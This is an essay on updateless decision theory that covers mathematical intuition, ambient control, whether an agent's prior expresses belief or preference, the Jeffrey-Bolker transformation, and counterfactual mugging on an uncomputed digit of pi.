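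A commenter on Wei Dai's 2009 post had suggested another possible answer to Nesov's question. The commenter imagined a designer with enough time and computing power to make a lookup table of the best output for every input, and proposed that the agent return the output that would be in that table. Each world would then be as probable as it seems to a designer who has calculated everything relevant, including what Omega's program would predict. This also makes a and b the designer's numbers. But no real designer can fill in the table, so the agent would have to estimate its entries with limited computing power, which would require something like mathematical intuition.

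### How a decision can control a probability

Nesov used the word "controlled" to mean what he called ambient control. He did not mean that the agent can change how Omega's coin landed by choosing differently, though the word may suggest that.

*Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) uses Newcomb's problem as an example. The world is a short program that takes no inputs. It runs the agent's program once to predict whether the agent will take one box or two, and fills the boxes based on that prediction. It then runs the agent's program again to get the actual choice, and returns the total amount in the boxes taken. The code determines the result, so there seems to be nothing left for the agent to affect.

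But the agent doesn't know the result, and it can work out conditional statements about it:

If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000.

If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.

The agent usually can't tell in advance whether "agent() = 1" is true, but it can make the statement true by returning 1. It then knows from the first conditional what the world program returns. The agent controls the program in the sense that facts about its decision determine facts about the program, even though it never changes any code.

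The agent may have to discover these connections for itself. In Nesov's second version, the predictor runs agent2(), a program that always gives the same answer as agent() but whose code may be completely different. If the agent considers only where its own code appears, it will conclude that taking both boxes adds $1,000 and changes nothing else. To solve the problem correctly, it has to work out that agent2() will give the same answer it does.

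Vladimir Slepnev had already described an algorithm for this in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). The agent searches proofs up to some maximum length for statements of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U". When the search ends, it performs the act A that corresponds to the largest U it has found.

This isn't obviously safe, because the agent is deterministic and will return only one of the two answers, and a conditional with a false premise is true whatever follows the "then". For an agent that returns 1, "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5" is true. Slepnev argues that false premises can't mislead the agent as long as arithmetic is consistent. If the agent could prove two different payoffs for the same act, it could derive a contradiction from the act, and from that it could prove that the act pays any amount. It would therefore perform the act, and the contradiction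 would follow from a true statement, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent.

When asked about this in 2012, Nesov described a further safeguard, in which the agent performs any act that it proves it won't perform. No such proof can then be sound, because the agent would immediately perform the act and make the conclusion false.

Mathematical intuition uses probabilities where Slepnev's algorithm uses proofs. During the exchange with McAllister, Nesov said that it estimates the probability that if the agent's program behaves in a given way, the world program runs in a given way. McAllister had a point when he said that the agent doesn't control the function M, since M stays the same throughout. But its values depend on the act or policy the agent is considering, which is what Nesov meant by control.

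The hitchhiker problem from earlier contains both kinds of probability. The designer can set q, the probability that the driver is a predictor, because no decision by the traveller affects it. But the probability that the traveller reaches town with such a driver is 1 if the traveller would pay and 0 if not. If a designer looked at how hitchhikers usually fare and fixed that probability at 0.5, the traveller would conclude that paying makes no difference, so it would not pay, and the driver would leave it in the desert. Nesov's objection is decisive against fixing probabilities like this second one, but it doesn't apply to q.

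### Could a designer forge the agent's estimates?

McAllister and Nesov had a longer argument about who decides what mathematical intuition outputs. It began with a game that Wei Dai had used to show that UDT1 needed revising. A world program runs two copies of the same agent, giving one the input 1 and the other the input 2. Each copy returns A or B, and each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match. Both copies care about the total, so U is 20 when the answers differ and 0 when they match.

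Suppose M gives each copy a probability of 1/2 that the other will return A. Then A and B are both worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 to each copy. If the agent breaks ties alphabetically, both copies return A and get nothing. UDT1.1 avoids this by comparing the four policies. "A on input 1, B on input 2" and "B on input 1, A on input 2" are both worth 20, and the other two are worth 0. Both copies calculate and break the tie in the same way, so they choose the same policy and collect $20 between them.

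McAllister replied that UDT1 could already win the game with a suitable M, and he supplied one. In the table below, AB means that copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B, and M assigns probability 1 to every history shown.

| If this copy | returns | M expects | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | A | AB | $20 |
| Copy 1 | B | BB | $0 |
| Copy 2 | A | AA | $0 |
| Copy 2 | B | AB | $20 |

Copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and they get the money.

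Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had picked the answer first and then written a mathematical intuition to support it. By the same method, Nesov said, a designer could "prove" that an agent acts correctly in any situation, or that it makes the worst possible choice. For example, we can change the last two rows so that M predicts BA if copy 2 returns A, and BB if it returns B. Copy 2 then expects $20 from A and nothing from B, so both copies return A and get nothing. Like McAllister's table, this one obeys all the formal rules.

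McAllister then looked for conditions that would rule out bad tables without mentioning which answer wins. He proposed three:

- M must be certain which history would follow from each output.
- The agent must actually get the amount of utility it expects from the output it chooses.
- If somebody interfered with one copy and made it return the other answer, the history that resulted must be the one M predicted for that answer.

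He worked through the possible tables case by case, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Together, the conditions require each copy to be right about what the other copy does. If both copies returned A, copy 1 would have to expect BA, worth $20, from returning B instead, so it would return B, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out both copies returning B. That leaves only two tables, one for AB and one for BA, and both lead to a win.

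This answers the charge of forgery, at least for this game. But Nesov asked which of the two tables the agent would have, and why mathematical intuition should be certain of either when the problem gives no reason to prefer one. McAllister thought the designer could choose between them by alphabetical order, and said that if the designer couldn't choose at all, nobody would build the agent. Nesov replied that designers choose a general algorithm for mathematical intuition, not its output for a particular game. The algorithm examines world programs and produces estimates, which may change when it has more time to compute. If it has no way to infer what will happen, he said, it should be uncertain, though some small detail might favor one outcome and allow the copies to coordinate.

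Nesov seems to be right on this point, because an agent that will meet situations its designer never foresaw can't carry a separate handwritten table for each. McAllister's conditions could still serve as tests for a general algorithm. The third looks especially useful because of an example that a reader of Slepnev's post gave that August. An agent gets 1,000 if it returns 1 and 5 if it returns anything else. Its mathematical intuition assigns 99% probability to the claim that returning 1 yields only 1, and 99% to the claim that returning 2 yields 5. The agent returns 2 and gets the 5 it expected. Both conditionals are true, the first because its premise is false, so a designer who checked the mathematical intuition only for false statements would find nothing wrong with it. McAllister's third condition would reveal the problem, because an agent forced to return 1 would get 1,000.

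But McAllister himself suspected that the third condition might exclude every winning agent in some other game, and Nesov's second version of Newcomb's problem appears to be such a game. Suppose the agent takes one box, agent2() predicts this correctly, and the large box holds $1,000,000. If somebody interferes with the agent's own run and makes it take both boxes, agent2() still predicts one box, so the agent gets $1,001,000. To meet the condition, M must predict that amount for taking both boxes, and an agent with such an M takes both. So no agent that takes one box can satisfy the condition, unless the interference also affects agent2().

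The conditions can also be too permissive. In the choice between $10 and $20, an agent that always takes $10 satisfies all three. It expects $10 and gets it. If it were forced to take $20 on one side of the coin, its answers to the two sides would differ and it would get nothing, as M predicted. UDT1.1 solves this by choosing the responses to both sides together.

Wei Dai asked whether McAllister's approach would extend to two agents with different preferences, where choosing a policy in advance helps less. In the example Wei Dai gave, each agent chooses C or D. If they choose different letters, the one that chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4; otherwise both get nothing. Each would like to be the one that chooses D, and there seems to be no principled way to decide which should. Nesov observed that two copies of one agent can rely on a decision made before their inputs differed, but two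 separate agents may never have had a common starting point. A designer's tie-breaking rule works here only if the other agent's designer chose a compatible one.

### What remains unexplained

Wei Dai defended mathematical intuition by arguing that other decision theories have gaps of the same kind. Evidential decision theory, which judges acts by what they would be evidence for, uses a prior without explaining where it comes from. Causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would cause, does the same with causal probabilities. Wei Dai called the gap an unsolved problem, "not refusal to formalize". The comparison is fair but incomplete, because UDT also needs a prior whenever its designer attaches probabilities to worlds, which makes mathematical intuition an additional gap.

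One response was to replace mathematical intuition with first-order logic, which is precise. LessWrong's *Ambient decision theory* describes a variant of UDT that does this, and lists Slepnev's post among its sources. A proof search can be defined exactly, and a designer could write one. But it helps little when the agent can't find a proof in the time available, and a reader of Slepnev's post pointed out that enumerating every proof would be too slow even for Newcomb's problem.

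Later work ran into the same difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that UDT did not fully solve the problem of decision-making. They named logical counterfactuals, claims about what would follow if a mathematical fact were otherwise, as one direction that gave them some optimism. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found a similar gap in functional decision theory, a variant of UDT developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The agent must suppose that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes on that supposition. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives intuitive reasons to expect its algorithm to have reasonable beliefs about such suppositions, but leaves the question open.

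In 2023 Wei Dai listed seven unsolved problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, three of which bear on mathematical intuition. The most direct is how to define logical conditionals or logical counterfactuals, and whether either definition leads to reasonable decisions. The central function, M, consists entirely of estimates of this kind, so fourteen years after writing the original post, Dai still didn't know what M should compute.

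Another problem is that UDT assumes an agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so that "does this program give the same answer as mine?" is a well-defined mathematical question. Humans don't have access to themselves in this form, and Wei Dai asks how they are supposed to reason about connections between their own answers and those of other programs. An artificial agent might be better placed, but even with its code it would still need a way to estimate the answer.

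According to the list, it also isn't clear how to make logical updatelessness work. A logically updateless agent would choose its policy from an early state of its mathematical knowledge, as an ordinary updateless agent does from an early state of its observations. In the 2010 exchange, Nesov expected mathematical intuition to give better estimates with more computing, but neither he nor McAllister settled how much computing an agent should do before it commits to a policy.

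The remaining four problems concern games between agents, reasoning about one's own place in the world, and self-interest. The problem with self-interest arises because U assigns values to execution histories, so it can't express a preference for $10 going to this copy of the agent rather than the other one. Humans seem to have preferences like that.

Wei Dai wrote that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had found definitive solutions to any of the seven problems and most were "wide open". Wei Dai also doubted whether UDT was on the right track. Some readers were more hopeful. One was working with Abram Demski to formalize logical updatelessness using logical inductors, and reported that they had run into several of the same problems. Another, who was developing a different mathematical theory of agents, argued that recent progress supported the intuition behind UDT, even if none of the old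 formalizations was correct. Wei Dai replied that an approach to a philosophical question can seem close to a final solution until a number of new problems turn up.

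## Whether the prior states a belief or a preference

Wei Dai suggested that the weights on world programs might measure how much one cares about each world. Whether they do affects what it means for a designer to get them wrong. A prior that states a belief can be mistaken, and a designer should try to make it accurate, but designers may set a prior that states a preference as they set the agent's other goals.

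### Four interpretations of a probability

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai (2009) considers what the weights on possible worlds mean. For example, the worlds in which a certain coin lands heads might have a total weight of 0.5. Dai lists four accounts of what such weights mean and finds a problem with each.

On the mainstream account, only one possible world is real, and 0.5 is the strength of one's belief that the coin lands heads in that world. Wei Dai objects that it seems arbitrary which world is real. Most possible worlds contain no life, so we would also have to be very lucky to be alive. And we know nothing about the process that determines which world is real, so we have no basis for choosing the probabilities.

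Perhaps all possible worlds are real, and 0.5 is one's degree of belief that one is in a world where the coin lands heads. Before any observation there is no reason to think one world more likely than another, but the weights can't all be equal. If there is a world for every whole number, equal positive weights add up to infinity and zero weights add up to zero, while probabilities must add up to 1. Some readers suggested using calculus, which can spread probability evenly over an interval. But a distribution that is even on one scale is uneven on another, so somebody has to choose the scale, as with the factory that makes cubes.

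Other people think worlds are real to different degrees, and that 0.5 measures how much "reality fluid" the heads worlds contain. It seems arbitrary for some worlds to get more of the fluid than others, and before observing anything we have no information about how much each world has.

Finally, all possible worlds may be real, with 0.5 expressing how much one cares about the heads worlds. An expected utility calculation multiplies the weights by utilities, so the weights can reasonably express values too. These weights are also arbitrary, but perhaps people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Wei Dai adds that a less favourable view is possible, in which this just adds another hard problem to the pile we call "values", where it may never be solved.

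All four accounts share a difficulty. A prior from before any observation should represent total ignorance, but any definite set of weights contains some information, and one can ask where it came from. Even a prior that favours worlds with short programs depends on the choice of programming language. One possible source is evolution, which may have built useful information into our genes. Wei Dai replies that we can trust this information only to the extent that evolution approximates Bayesian updating, and then evolution needed a prior too.

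Wei Dai leans towards the view that a prior expresses how much an agent cares about different possible worlds, because this view best tolerates arbitrariness in the prior and fits well with updateless decision theory (UDT). These reasons make the view convenient, but they are weak evidence that it is true. When a reader asked why the interpretation matters if everyone behaves the same way regardless, Wei Dai answered that each interpretation suggests a different approach to finding the right prior.

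### Why an updateless agent's choices fit both readings

An updateless agent with separate weights on worlds scores a policy by adding up weight times utility across those worlds. Multiplying a world's weight by some positive number and dividing its utilities by the same number leaves the product unchanged.

Two agents face counterfactual mugging. The first gives heads and tails a weight of 0.5 each. The second gives heads 0.8 and tails 0.2, but its utilities are 0.625 times the first agent's on heads and 2.5 times the first agent's on tails.

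| | Weight | Utility of the outcome if it pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, heads | 0.5 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| First agent, tails | 0.5 | −100 | −50 |
| Second agent, heads | 0.8 | 6,250 | 5,000 |
| Second agent, tails | 0.2 | −250 | −50 |

Both agents value paying at 4,950, and they agree about every other policy too. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell whether an agent thinks heads is likely or cares a great deal about what happens on heads. The same method works for any number of worlds and any new weights, as long as the weights are all positive. A world with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the score, however large its finite utility.

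Asking the agent for its probabilities may not help. Suppose we ask both agents how likely heads is and reward them with the logarithm of the probability they give to the side that comes up. The second agent then chooses the x that maximizes

0.8 × 0.625 × log x + 0.2 × 2.5 × log(1 − x)

This agent's own weight on heads is 0.8, but its answer reflects the products. Both coefficients are 0.5, so it answers 0.5, as the first agent does.

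An observer could separate weight from utility by learning, from something other than the agent's choices, that a dollar matters equally to the agent on heads and on tails. Financial analysts face a similar problem when they infer probabilities from option prices. If a market crash has a 10% chance and a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in a crash as otherwise, prices will imply a chance of 0.15 / 1.05, or about 14%. Analysts call this a risk-neutral probability. It is useful for pricing but is not a forecast of how often markets crash.

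### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

A more general result, named after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, covers agents that also assign probabilities to their own acts. Jeffrey's *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977) cites the main works behind it, including his book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and Bolker's 1967 paper on axioms for utility and subjective probability together.

Let each possibility x specify everything relevant, including what the agent does, and give it a probability p(x) and a utility u(x). An event A is a set of possibilities, such as all those in which the agent turns left. Let P(A) be the sum of the probabilities in A, and let Q(A) be the sum of the products p(x) × u(x). The expected utility of A is

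V(A) = Q(A) / P(A)

Now replace P and Q with mixtures of the two:

P′(A) = aP(A) + bQ(A)

Q′(A) = cP(A) + dQ(A)

The new expected utility is V′ = (c + dV) / (a + bV). If ad − bc is positive and every possibility still has a positive probability, V′ increases whenever V does, so the agent ranks all events in the same order. When b is 0, this is the familiar rule that multiplying all utilities by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't affect any choice. When b is not 0, the probabilities change as well.

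For example, an agent must turn left or right without knowing where the town is. In one world, the town is on the left and a swamp on the right. In the other, a village is on the left and the town on the right. The town is worth 1.25, the village 1 and the swamp 0.5. With a = 0, b = 1, c = −1 and d = 0, each new probability is the old product p × u, and each new utility is −1/u.

| Town is | Agent turns | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
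|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.3125 | −0.8 |
| left | right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | −2 |
| right | left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | −1 |
| right | right | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.3125 | −0.8 |

With the old numbers, turning left has an expected utility of 1.125 and turning right has 0.875. With the new ones, the values are about −0.89 and −1.14, so the agent still turns left.

Nesov pointed out in 2009 that P and Q only serve to represent the agent's preferences, so there is no reason to treat P rather than Q as the agent's beliefs. He also showed that an agent's preferences limit which priors can represent them. Suppose an agent prefers outcome a to b and b to c. If all three are equally likely, it must also prefer "a or c" to "b or c". But if a has a probability of 0.1, b and c have 0.45 each, and the utilities are 3, 2 and 0, then "b or c" has an expected utility of 1 and "a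 or c" only about 0.55, so the agent prefers "b or c". No choice of utilities can represent these preferences with an even prior.

Nesov concluded that choosing a prior is part of working out what one values. Human values are complicated, so he expected no simple rule to produce the right prior. One reader replied that many events don't correspond to any act the agent could take, so the preferences that would rule out a prior may never affect what it does. Nesov later added that probability is much more separate from preference for someone who starts with a world and only a vague idea of how to act in it. Designers are often in that position.

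In this example, the transformation also makes the probability that the town is on the left depend on which way the agent turns, although turning can't move the town. The probability is about 0.56 if the agent turns left and 0.29 if it turns right, whereas with the old numbers it was the same either way. A designer who requires the weights on worlds to be independent of the agent's policy, as McAllister's restriction does, can reject the new numbers for that reason. The simpler rescaling of weights and utilities meets this requirement, so it is a more serious problem for anyone trying to infer an updateless agent's beliefs from its choices.

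Joyce (1999), in a book on causal decision theory, rejects the underlying approach, arguing in a discussion of Bolker's theorem that it is wrong-headed to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of preference. If Joyce is right, beliefs have standards of their own, such as fitting the evidence, and the prior isn't a matter of preference just because preferences fail to single one out. Jaynes similarly began with conditions on reasonable belief and brought in utilities afterwards. I find no answer to Joyce's objection in the mathematics of the transformation, which starts from preferences and so can't show that there is nothing more to belief than preference.

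### Does a caring reading allow any prior at all?

One reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked whether, on the caring account, a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste. The reader then proposed a "wishful thinking" prior, which gives nearly all its weight to worlds where everything turns out as one would like, and asked why anyone should worry about the difficult worlds when there are infinitely many of these pleasant ones.

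Wei Dai replied that this isn't the reader's actual prior, because the reader also cares about other worlds. People don't rewrite their utility functions to make everything infinitely good, and they have the same reason not to rewrite their priors. Wei Dai then asked whether the reader would start putting all their money into lottery tickets if somebody proved that all possible worlds are real. Anyone who wouldn't do so, Wei Dai argued, already cares more about the simpler worlds. The reader called this a good point.

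The reply works better for people than for new agents, which have no preferences until a designer supplies them. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1, the prize is $1,000, and one ticket in 10,000 wins, so each ticket loses 90 cents on average. If a designer gives winning a weight of 0.01, the agent values each ticket at $10 and keeps buying. The agent isn't making an error by its own standards, because it cares very little about the worlds where it loses money over many tickets. But the designer who pays for the tickets will almost certainly end up poorer, and would presumably call the weight a mistake.

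The caring account also has trouble explaining why some priors predict better than others. Ten coin tosses can produce 1,024 sequences, and 672 of them contain four, five or six heads. If all the sequences are real and we count each one once, about two-thirds of the people who toss the coins see roughly even results. But someone could care nine times as much about heads as about tails on every toss, even though caring has no effect on the coin. Those weights correspond to expecting nine heads in ten, and most people who have tossed coins know that this predicts badly.

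A defender could say that the person's weights predict well in some worlds but not in ours. There would then be a fact about which world we live in, and people could have true or false beliefs about it. Another reader made a similar point with an altruist who learns that the coin landed tails and is nearly certain of being in a tails world, but still cares about the heads worlds. That certainty can't be a measure of caring. The reader suggested that a probability might also reflect how much one can influence a world. In UDT, the agent can keep its weights and still learn where its acts have effects.

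The belief account lets us say that a prior was wrong, but it gives no method for finding a better one before the first observation.

### Bets on money, chocolate and distant planets

The question came up again in 2026, in a series of posts that begins with *Probabilities are not the right concept* (David Matolcsi, 2026). The first post probably appeared between January and May, because Matolcsi treats 1 June 2026 as a future date and gives the end of the Russia-Ukraine war in 2026 as an example of an open question.

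Matolcsi likes the idea that probabilities are subjective, but thinks that a friend who gives a 50% chance to Bigfoot standing in the next room must be wrong in some important sense. A probability can be defined by the odds at which a person is equally willing to bet either way, but bets also depend on what the winnings are worth. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting $1 if there is no hyperinflation and $10 if there is. Their probability of hyperinflation is 1/11 if money is worth the same in both cases, but 1/2 if hyperinflation makes a dollar worth a tenth as much.

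Replacing money with pleasant experiences leads to a different problem. In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number between 0 and 1 is below p. Her probability of heads is the value of p that makes her indifferent between the two options.

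If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, betting on heads is worth 0.5 and betting on the number is worth 0.5p + 0.5 × 2p, so p is 1/3. If eating the same chocolate twice is no better than eating it once, what counts is the chance of getting at least one:

0.5p + 0.5 × [1 − (1 − p)²] = 0.5

The solution is about 0.382, so Beauty's "probability" depends on her view of repeated experiences. One reply to the post argued that no human can have exactly the same experience twice, so the two chocolates should count double. That would settle this case, but not the general question of how to compare the prizes.

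In Matolcsi's cleanest version, the prize is a happy new planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects its value. The person chooses between getting the planet if the event happens and getting it if a random number falls below p. This works for rain or hyperinflation, but not for a question like "am I in a simulation?", because it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. For such questions, Matolcsi gives up on probabilities and asks which act leads to the better world.

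Several replies defended probability as a measure of belief. One reader argued that we judge the friend by whether Bigfoot is likely to be in the room, and that we don't need a definition of probability to do this, any more than we need a definition of truth to say true things. Another objected that the betting definition rules out imprecise probabilities without an argument. When somebody else wrote that probabilities are "caring measures" and that UDT got this right, the same reader objected to the word "caring", arguing that people expect the sun to rise because they accept certain standards of reasoning, not because they care more about worlds where it rises, even if neither is objective.

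The defender of caring answered that a sufficiently advanced civilization could control whether the sun rises, so the probability would depend on its values. But such control doesn't seem to show that the civilization's earlier weights on possible worlds were preferences. Matolcsi sympathized with the caring account but doubted that it follows from UDT. The rescaling example supports that doubt, because the same updateless choices are consistent with the prior being either a belief or a preference.

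The last post in the series, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (Matolcsi, 2026), treats the weights as part of moral philosophy. Matolcsi divides them among many ways of caring about worlds and gives only about 0.1% to caring about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. Much of the rest goes to caring about other qualities, such as how dramatic or good a world is. He considers it "cheating" to start with a prior that gives weight only to simple worlds, because people find that prior appealing after they have seen how well simple physical laws work.

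Matolcsi argues that these weights don't justify acting as if dragons could appear at any moment, because an agent that sees an orderly world has little influence over dramatic ones. He assumes that only 0.1% of the weight on worlds that aren't simple depends on what happens in worlds that look simple, and he divides this by four because the connection is far-fetched. That leaves about 0.025%, compared with 0.1% for the simple worlds, so the other worlds account for about 20% of the agent's influence. He lowers their share to 1% after allowing for the importance of the present period and for how hard it is to know what would help the stranger worlds.

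Matolcsi admits that the numbers are more or less made up. The argument still shows how an agent could keep strange weights yet behave fairly normally, which partly answers the worry about wishful thinking. But it relies on estimates of how acts in an orderly world affect other worlds, and those estimates can be wrong, as beliefs can.

### What a designer may do on each reading

If the prior states a belief, the designer has reason to investigate before building the agent and to spread probability over possibilities that later evidence might support. An updateless agent keeps its prior, so the designer also has reason to provide in advance some way of correcting the belief.

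If the prior states a preference, the designer can choose the weights directly, and no experiment can refute them. But the designer must choose the weights and the utilities together. Suppose an agent with even weights can accept a gamble that gains 100 on heads and loses 150 on tails. Accepting is worth −25, so the agent declines. If the designer changes the weights to 0.8 for heads and 0.2 for tails but leaves the utilities alone, accepting is worth 50, so the agent accepts. To keep the original preferences, the designer must also change the utilities to 62.5 and −375.

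A designer who treats the prior as a preference may still have reason not to fix it permanently, because people can be wrong about what they value or change their minds after thinking about it. Matolcsi expects to leave most decisions about the weights, along with the rest of his moral views, to a long period of reflection. A designer who agreed would want the agent's weights to remain open to revision, though for a different reason from a designer who worried about false beliefs.

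The numbers a designer supplies will rarely be pure preferences. A designer who gives a weight of 0.9 to worlds in which a bridge can carry a loaded lorry is relying on what people have learned about bridges. If the bridge is weak, the lorry will fall however much the designer cares about the worlds where it holds. The view that weights express preferences is more plausible for the weights a designer would assign without using anything anyone has observed. It doesn't extend to the estimates an agent makes by mathematical intuition, because an agent that misjudges what Omega's program will predict is wrong about that program, whatever the agent cares about.

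## A bet on an uncomputed digit of pi

An agent that runs for a long time will work out mathematical facts that its designer never had time to calculate, and it can do this by computation alone, without new observations. If it keeps its designer's probabilities for mathematical claims as well as for coins, it will sometimes have to act as if a claim has a 50% chance of being true when it can prove the claim is false.

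### Omega replaces the coin

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. An even digit counts as tails and an odd one as heads, and the payments stay the same. The digit is 8, so Omega asks you for $100. Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin flip, unlike a mathematical truth, could have turned out differently.

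Wei Dai's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) presents a harder version, in which Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. The designer can't compute the digit before writing the agent, but the agent will be able to. Having no reason to favour even or odd, the designer gives each 50%. Paying is then worth $4,950 on average, as it was with a fair coin, so the designer builds an agent that pays. Later the agent calculates the digit, finds that it is even, and meets Omega. Omega asks for $100 because of a fact that now seems as certain to the agent as 2 + 2 = 4.

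The argument for paying anyway treats the agent as a designer. Suppose an AI can't compute the digit but must write a program that can. The program will face Omega, and the AI collects whatever the program wins. Omega asks for money only if the digit is even, so once Omega has asked, computing the digit gives the program no new information. The AI therefore only has to decide whether the program pays when asked, which is the same as deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI willing to bet on digits of pi at these odds will take it. If an agent should always act as it would have wanted its successor to act, it should pay, however obvious the digit has become.

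On this argument, an updateless agent needs a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that reflects what its designer didn't know. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* calls this conclusion startling, because the agent would keep accepting bargains to benefit copies of itself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

An agent that keeps the prior still has reason to do arithmetic. Suppose somebody offers the agent $10 for correctly naming the parity of the digit. By the designer's probabilities, always answering "even" is worth $5 and calculating the answer is worth $10, so a designer who doesn't know the digit would want the agent to calculate it. The designer's ignorance changes what the agent does only when its payoff if the digit is odd depends on what it would do if the digit were even, much as with the linked worlds of the original problem.

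### What the agent would do if the digit were different

If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done on finding it even. An agent that calculates correctly would never find that. Nesov answers that the agent's program contains a procedure for checking whether the digit is odd, so Omega can replace the procedure's result with its opposite and run the altered program. The altered program is only slightly different from the original and contains no contradiction.

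Wei Dai asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, and how Omega would compute a world in which 0 is odd. Wei Dai also denied that there is an objective answer to what an agent with a given program would do if the digit were even. The answer depends on how Omega's program constructs the counterfactual, so an agent that knew Omega's program would rewrite itself to suit it. In that case, any decision procedure could lead an agent to want to rewrite itself. The difficulty goes away if Omega only considers what the agent would do if told that the digit is even, because anyone can run the agent's program on that input. But an agent that checked the digit would then know it had been lied to.

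Nesov replied that a distant digit of pi has little to do with anything else the agent knows, so Omega can find the one place where it enters the program. The evenness of 1 is connected to much more, so the surgery would be harder. The same discussion included a simple example of the difficulty, the question of what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Somebody who multiplies in decimal might say 38, but a program that multiplies in binary may never use the fact that 3 × 3 = 9.

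Wei Dai also suggested how an agent could pay without believing in impossible worlds. An agent whose calculation returns "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or the agent itself is the altered copy that Omega is running. So it doesn't know the digit, and it pays for the same reason its designer would. This works only if Omega predicts by running altered copies.

The 2012 discussion produced a more general rule. If the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true because their premise is false. Under the rule, Omega could accept whichever statement has the shorter proof. If the agent's program simply hands over the money on request, the proof that it pays takes a few lines, but a proof that it refuses has to calculate the digit to reach a contradiction. One reader objected that this would penalize an agent unfairly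 if the digit happened to have a very short proof. The reply was that perhaps a mathematical fact can serve as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. If Omega had used "1 = 1", the designer would have known the result and had no reason to build an agent that pays. That seems the best answer to the worry about 2 + 2 = 5, since no designer was ever unsure whether it was true.

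### Whether to use a fact that everyone now knows

Some readers saw no difference between an uncomputed digit of pi and a coin flip. One imagined an ordinary fact written down in a safe whose combination can be found by solving a mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe then feels exactly like not knowing the mathematics.

Nesov thought that learning a mathematical fact differs from making an observation. In the usual updateless picture, an agent learns from an observation which of its possible worlds it is in, and the other worlds keep their value. But the agent can learn from a mathematical fact that one of those worlds was never possible and so has no value to trade for.

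He was discussing *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012), in which Wei Dai raises the stakes and adds a second player. You want only paperclips. Omega has calculated that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and so has given you control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have given a staples maximizer control of a universe that can produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. You check the digit and find that it is odd. The staples maximizer now asks you to hand over control, arguing that before either of you knew the digit, you would both have agreed to swap.

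Before you calculate the digit, agreeing to swap gives you an expected 0.5 × 10^20 paperclips and refusing gives you 0.5 × 10^10. After you calculate it, swapping gives you none. Nesov first answered that you should keep control. He argued that two players who coordinate need to set aside only the knowledge they don't share, and here both know the digit. Wei Dai asked what you would do if Omega had described the game first and let you rewrite yourself before you could compute the digit. It seems right to turn yourself into an agent that swaps, so a theory that implies you should keep control also implies that you should replace that theory if you get the chance beforehand.

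Nesov then said that he no longer knew how to make decisions in problems like this. It seemed wrong to him that learning the digit should leave both players worse off, whatever the digit was. He later argued that this was not a problem, because knowledge makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker, but he then withdrew that argument too.

Another reader pointed out that about half of all digits are even, so an agent that meets many such games does far better by cooperating every time. Nesov agreed, but said this was a different problem from the one about a single digit. But a designer has to choose one procedure for all the digits the agent might meet, so the problem of many games is the relevant one for the designer.

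In Wei Dai's practical example, two people who want different things from an AI are building it together. They can agree now on how much weight it will give each person's goals, before they know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it can serve each goal. Or they can program the two sets of goals separately and let the AI set the weights later by a formal method of bargaining. If they wait, the weights can be based on better information, but they lose any bargain that both would have accepted only without that information.

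*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes a series of attempts to construct a logical prior for a variant of this problem, ending with an idea that seemed to work. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California.) Researchers still considered the general problem open years later.

### Pricing mathematical claims

The designer's 50% is harder to justify than it looks. *Logical Induction* distinguishes two ways to be unsure what a computer will output when you know its program. You may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss you didn't see. Or you may not have worked out the answer, as when the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi. The second is logical uncertainty, and you can reduce it just by thinking.

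Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. If A implies B, the axioms require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In the logician's sense of "implies", every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain that the digit is a 7. Every consistent possible world has the same digits of pi, so a designer who gives even and odd 50% each gives half the weight to worlds that contain a contradiction nobody has found.

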